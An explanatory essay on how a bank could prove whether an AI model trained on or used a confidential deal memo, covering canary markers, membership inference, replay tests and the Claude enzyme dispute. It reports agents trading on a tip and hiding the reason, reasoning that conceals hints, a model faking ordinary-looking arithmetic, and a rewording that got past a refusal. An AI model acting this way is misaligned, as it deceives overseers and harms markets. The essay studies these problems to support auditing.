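The bank can prepare better evidence by planting invented facts in its confidential folders before any training. Suppose it picks a fictitious reference code at random from 10,000 possible codes and puts it in the deal folder. It later gives the model the text before the code and ranks all 10,000 codes by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model never trained on the folder, the planted code is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming first.

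Several markers together can reveal a weak trace that one marker could not establish. In one experiment by Schwarzschild and colleagues, a code that appeared only once in training typically ranked in the top 6 percent. One such result could easily be luck, but the probability of five of ten independent markers ranking that high by chance would be about 1 in 7,700.

Finding a marker in a model shows that the model trained on something from the folder, but not necessarily the memo. A missing marker shows less, because the model may not have memorized the marker, or an engineer may have deleted the odd-looking file and kept the rest. The bank also has to keep the markers secret from anyone who might remove them. It can't plant a marker in a model that has finished training, so an investigator who arrives after the trade often has only the memo and the model.

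### Membership inference

Membership inference means trying to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a second model to recognize how a target model's predictions on its training records differ from its predictions on new ones. They tested this on data that included hospital discharge records and showed that models built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services could be vulnerable.

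For a language model, the simplest test is to measure its loss on the memo. A low loss may mean that the model has seen the text, but a memo full of stock legal phrases is easy to predict even for a model that has never seen it. Researchers have tried to correct for this by looking only at the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability, or by comparing the loss with another model's loss on the same text or with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it.

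Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests also frequently mistake records that resemble the training data for training records. They imagine an auditor telling a jury that a company unlawfully used sensitive data, and the company responding by showing how often the test is wrong about similar records. At the bank, the seriousness of such an error would depend on which similar text the model had trained on. If it was a draft of the memo with the same price, the test would have identified the wrong document, but the model would still have trained on the secret price. If it was a public announcement of a similar deal, the accusation would be false.

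Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*. To convince a third party, an accuser must show that the test would rarely flag a model that had never seen the text. Measuring that error rate requires otherwise identical models trained without the text, and nobody outside the developer can build those for a large commercial model. Random markers avoid the problem because the person who picks the marker knows the odds of a chance match. Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarked training data and extraction of the data from the model as proof.

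### MemGuard-Alpha

The mistakes in *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) show that it is easy to underestimate how hard this verification is. The paper tried to detect which financial forecasts were contaminated by outcomes the model remembered, and to remove them from a trading strategy. It tested seven open models, with 124 million to 7 billion weights, on 42,800 short prompts about 50 large American companies, covering January 2019 to June 2024. A typical prompt gave a date and a ticker symbol and stopped just before the closing price. The paper applied five versions of membership inference to score the 299,600 combinations of prompt and model.

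A date counted as seen if it came before the model's training cutoff. GPT-2's cutoff was October 2019 and Qwen2.5's was March 2024, so dates between the two were seen for Qwen2.5 but unseen for GPT-2. On the scale used to measure success, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The first score combined the membership tests with a measure of how far the date fell before the cutoff. It was perfect, but the result was circular because that distance also defined which dates counted as seen. Without the distance measure, the five tests together scored between 0.868 and 0.895.

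Even this could reflect changes in the companies and prices over five years, so the researchers held the date fixed and tested which of the seven models had it in their training period. The best test appeared to reach 0.99. But the larger Qwen model gives almost any text a higher probability than GPT-2 does and has the later cutoff, so a test could get the right answer just by distinguishing Qwen from GPT-2. When the researchers adjusted the scores for each model's usual level, using any of three methods, average success fell to between 0.487 and 0.537, which showed that the tests had distinguished between models without detecting memory.

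One model, TinyLlama, still seemed to be an exception at 0.93, but slow changes over time explain its results better than memory does. Success fell to 0.79 for dates within twelve months of the cutoff and to 0.38 within three months. If memory were the reason, the test should have worked best close to the cutoff, where seen and unseen dates differ little except in whether the model was trained on them.

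The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported a Sharpe ratio of 4.11 and a 49 percent improvement from filtering out suspect forecasts. The researchers withdrew those claims after peer review prompted them to audit their work. They had charged trading costs to the comparison strategies but not to their own. They had also treated dates about three weeks apart as consecutive trading days, which inflated every Sharpe ratio by a factor of about 4.5. The filter had removed nothing for 56.7 percent of company-date pairs.

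A corrected filter achieved a Sharpe ratio of 0.37, compared with 0.22 for no filter and 0.38 for leaving out the weakest model. Two statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether the filter had helped. The researchers had 277 trading days of data and estimate that they would need about 862 to detect a difference of that size reliably.

The study doesn't rule out using membership inference at the bank, because no model had trained on the researchers' own prompts, and a date before the cutoff doesn't guarantee that the model trained on that day's price. A memo that the assistant trained on 45 times during fine-tuning is easier to detect, and membership inference worked well in most of Jayaraman and colleagues' tests on fine-tuned adapters. But the choice of comparison model matters, because a consultant who compared the memo's loss in the bank's assistant with its loss in another vendor's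 model could find a large gap unrelated to the memo.

### What the model's silence proves

Compliance staff can also ask the assistant about the target and look for signs of the bid. Suppose they ask 3,000 questions and find none. If p is the true rate of leaks and the tests are independent, the chance of n clean answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that 95 percent confidence allows is the one at which this chance is 5 percent:

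(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A model that leaks nothing in 3,000 tests could still leak forbidden information in 1 of every 1,000 answers. A trading desk that asked it 500 questions a day could then receive a leak every other day on average.

The bound holds only for questions like those in the test. If the model has learned to refuse questions like "Is anyone bidding for this company?", the staff learn little more from 3,000 rewordings than from one. An altered request may still get past the refusal, as it did when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced the Harry Potter novel. A model may also recognize a test and answer more carefully. Traders' ordinary questions, taken from the assistant's logs, make a better sample than questions compliance staff invent.

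The staff can learn more from each question if they can read the model's probabilities. A model that never outputs "52" may still give it a probability of 20 percent after "the offer price is", while 51 and 53 get 1 percent each. The bank would then have to check that a model without the inside information didn't also favour 52. Lookahead Propensity also uses a model's probabilities.

A positive result can be much stronger evidence than a negative one. If the assistant reproduces a distinctive paragraph of the memo that is neither in the prompt nor public, coincidence is very unlikely. But this shows only that the model has memorized the text. The trader may have asked about something else and received an answer that the text did not affect.

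### Replaying the decision

If the memo was in the context, the bank can measure its influence. It copies the saved context, removes the memo from the copy, and runs the same version of the model on both. Because answers vary from run to run, the bank has to run the model many times on each version of the context and compare how often the assistant recommends buying.

Suppose the true rate is 50 percent without the memo and 56 percent with it. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of runs on each side is

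n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.56 × 0.44) ÷ (0.56 − 0.50)² ≈ 1,080

If the rise were 3 points instead of 6, the bank would need about 4,350 runs on each side. With 100 runs on each side, the bank would miss a rise from 50 to 60 percent about 70 percent of the time, so a small test that finds nothing is poor evidence that the model did not use forbidden information.

A tester can learn more from the assistant's valuations than from its yes-or-no recommendations. If the valuations vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 dollars, roughly ten runs with the forbidden information and ten without it are enough to detect a rise from 42 to 49 dollars. A bank that saves only the final order loses this information.

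The comparison also has to remove every restricted passage. If the context included an email that quoted the memo, deleting only the memo could leave the valuation at 49 and make the bid look irrelevant. The bank should then replace the deleted passages with the next-best permitted ones, because the search system would have returned those instead. For an agent, the bank must replay the prices and search results recorded on the day of the trade, since live tools would now return news of the takeover. It also needs the same model version, which a vendor may have withdrawn.

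Even when the memo has a clear effect on average, it may be uncertain whether it caused a particular trade. Suppose the memo raises the rate of buying from 50 to 56 percent and never turns a purchase into a refusal. Of every 56 purchases made with the memo in the context, 50 would have happened anyway, so the memo caused about 11 percent of them. If the rate had gone from 5 to 90 percent, the memo would have caused about 94 percent. Depending on the rates, the replay could therefore help the bank or badly hurt it under a use standard, but it would do little for the bank under a possession standard. The replay also tests only the assistant, because a human trader who has read about the bid cannot repeat the decision without that knowledge.

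### Facts in the weights need a reference model

To measure the effect of a memo that was used in fine-tuning, the bank needs a reference model that starts from the same vendor model and is trained with the same settings on the same files, except for the deal documents. The difference between the two models' valuations estimates how much the deal documents contributed. The bank cannot get this estimate from the fine-tuned model alone, because the memo is not in the prompt, where it could be deleted, and it affects every answer in the same way even if the bank repeats the trader's question 1,000 times. A bank that retrains its assistant to get rid of the memo already has a reference model, as long as it keeps the contaminated version for comparison and changes nothing else in the new one.

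Two training runs can differ by chance, so a gap of 7 dollars for one company is not enough to show that the deal documents had an effect. The bank could ask both models to value the target and 1,000 companies with no connection to any deal. Perhaps only four of those companies' valuations would rise by 17 percent or more between the models, as the target's did. In that case, a rise that large would have a probability of about half a percent if the deal documents had no effect. Training several models of each kind would give stronger evidence but cost more.

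If the memo entered a vendor's pretraining data, only the vendor could build the reference model, and doing so might cost as much as building the original. An earlier release from the same vendor is not a substitute because it differs in size, training data and later tuning, any of which could change a valuation.

### The model's explanation of its own answer

An explanation is easy to get from a model, and many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested how often this reasoning reveals what influenced an answer. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, then examined the cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek's in 39 percent.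 One hint came with a statement that someone had obtained it through unauthorized access, which is close to the bank's situation. Claude mentioned that hint 41 percent of the time and DeepSeek 19 percent.

Both models are now old, and newer ones may disclose more. But the researchers had to ask each question with and without the hint to know that it had mattered, so they relied on a replay to check the explanation. If the assistant writes in its reasoning that the target is worth more because of the bid, that is good evidence against the bank. If it cites only profit margins, that is weak evidence in the bank's favor, since the agents that traded on a tip in the experiments by Onyame and colleagues usually hid the reason.

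Interpretability research looks at a model's internal activity instead of its words. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku dealt with a calculation it couldn't do when the user had suggested an answer. The model worked backwards from the suggestion to an intermediate figure that would produce it, while its written steps looked like ordinary arithmetic. An assistant might similarly choose a profit margin that leads to 49 dollars. However, the paper reports that the method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts tried.

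*Anthropic cracks Claude's black box open. Banks may benefit* (Cao, 2026) suggests that Anthropic's newer work on how Claude processes information could help banks with governance. Such methods can add to the evidence that a particular fact influenced an answer. To clear the bank, researchers would have to show that no path led from the memo to the valuation, including paths they had not thought to look for. The bank would also need access to the model's internal activity, which vendors of commercial models seldom give.

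### The dispute over Claude's enzyme discovery

A dispute in biology shows how useful these kinds of evidence are when one side holds nearly all of them. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. It sits next to a partner gene and a long series of repeats that resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a well-known gene-editing tool. Nobody yet knows what the new system does.

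The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Claude's claimed enzyme discovery matched the team's work. The team had studied the enzymes for four years without publishing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) reports his concern that Anthropic had trained later models on this information, and the company's reply that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team cannot see them.

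CNN had covered the controversy by October 8 in Hunt (2026), *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre told CNN that he had kept dissertation drafts and analyses in a private Claude account, and said, "It is essentially the same finding". He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and said he could not show that it had. He thought it more plausible that the search had involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the company's account implied.

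Outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's training records to see whether the drafts entered the model. The company's denial is specific, and an auditor with access to those records could check it. Mestre has no copy of the model trained without his drafts for comparison, so a membership test on them would face the objection that Zhang, Das and colleagues raised.

The team's nickname, "jumbotrons", might have served as an accidental marker. If a model released before the dispute had connected the nickname with these enzymes without searching the web, that would have suggested that its training data included the drafts or something quoting them. Failure to make the connection would have proved little. Newspapers have since printed the nickname, so a future model could learn the connection from them.

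The similarity of the two findings is also weaker evidence than it looks. Neither the agents nor the Copenhagen team chose at random, and both had reason to notice striking repeats. The overlap was therefore more likely than the 0.6 percent chance that a randomly picked candidate would have had of being among the 20 systems the agents wrote up, out of about 3,500. Other researchers also knew of the enzymes. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times, "Many of us know about these systems." Similarly, a trading desk that buys shares in a takeover target before the bid may have had the memo, or may have liked the company for the same reasons as the bidder.

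In Anthropic's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues offer evidence about how Claude reached the finding. They say that session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognizing the unusual repeats. They attribute the recognition to internal signals in the company's Mythos 5 model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that the agents looked at the sequences and did not just recite a result. It can't rule out a subtler influence, because a model that had learned from someone's drafts that such repeats matter might examine the same DNA and describe it in the same words.

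The most direct test would be to repeat the search many times with a reference model that had never trained on the drafts. If Anthropic's statement is right, the model it used had never trained on them either, and settling the dispute again depends on the training records. Mestre is stopping all use of Claude, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. A bank that suspected a vendor of training on its deal memo would be in much the same position as Mestre, unless it had put random markers in its documents before sending them or had a contractual right to audit the vendor's training data.
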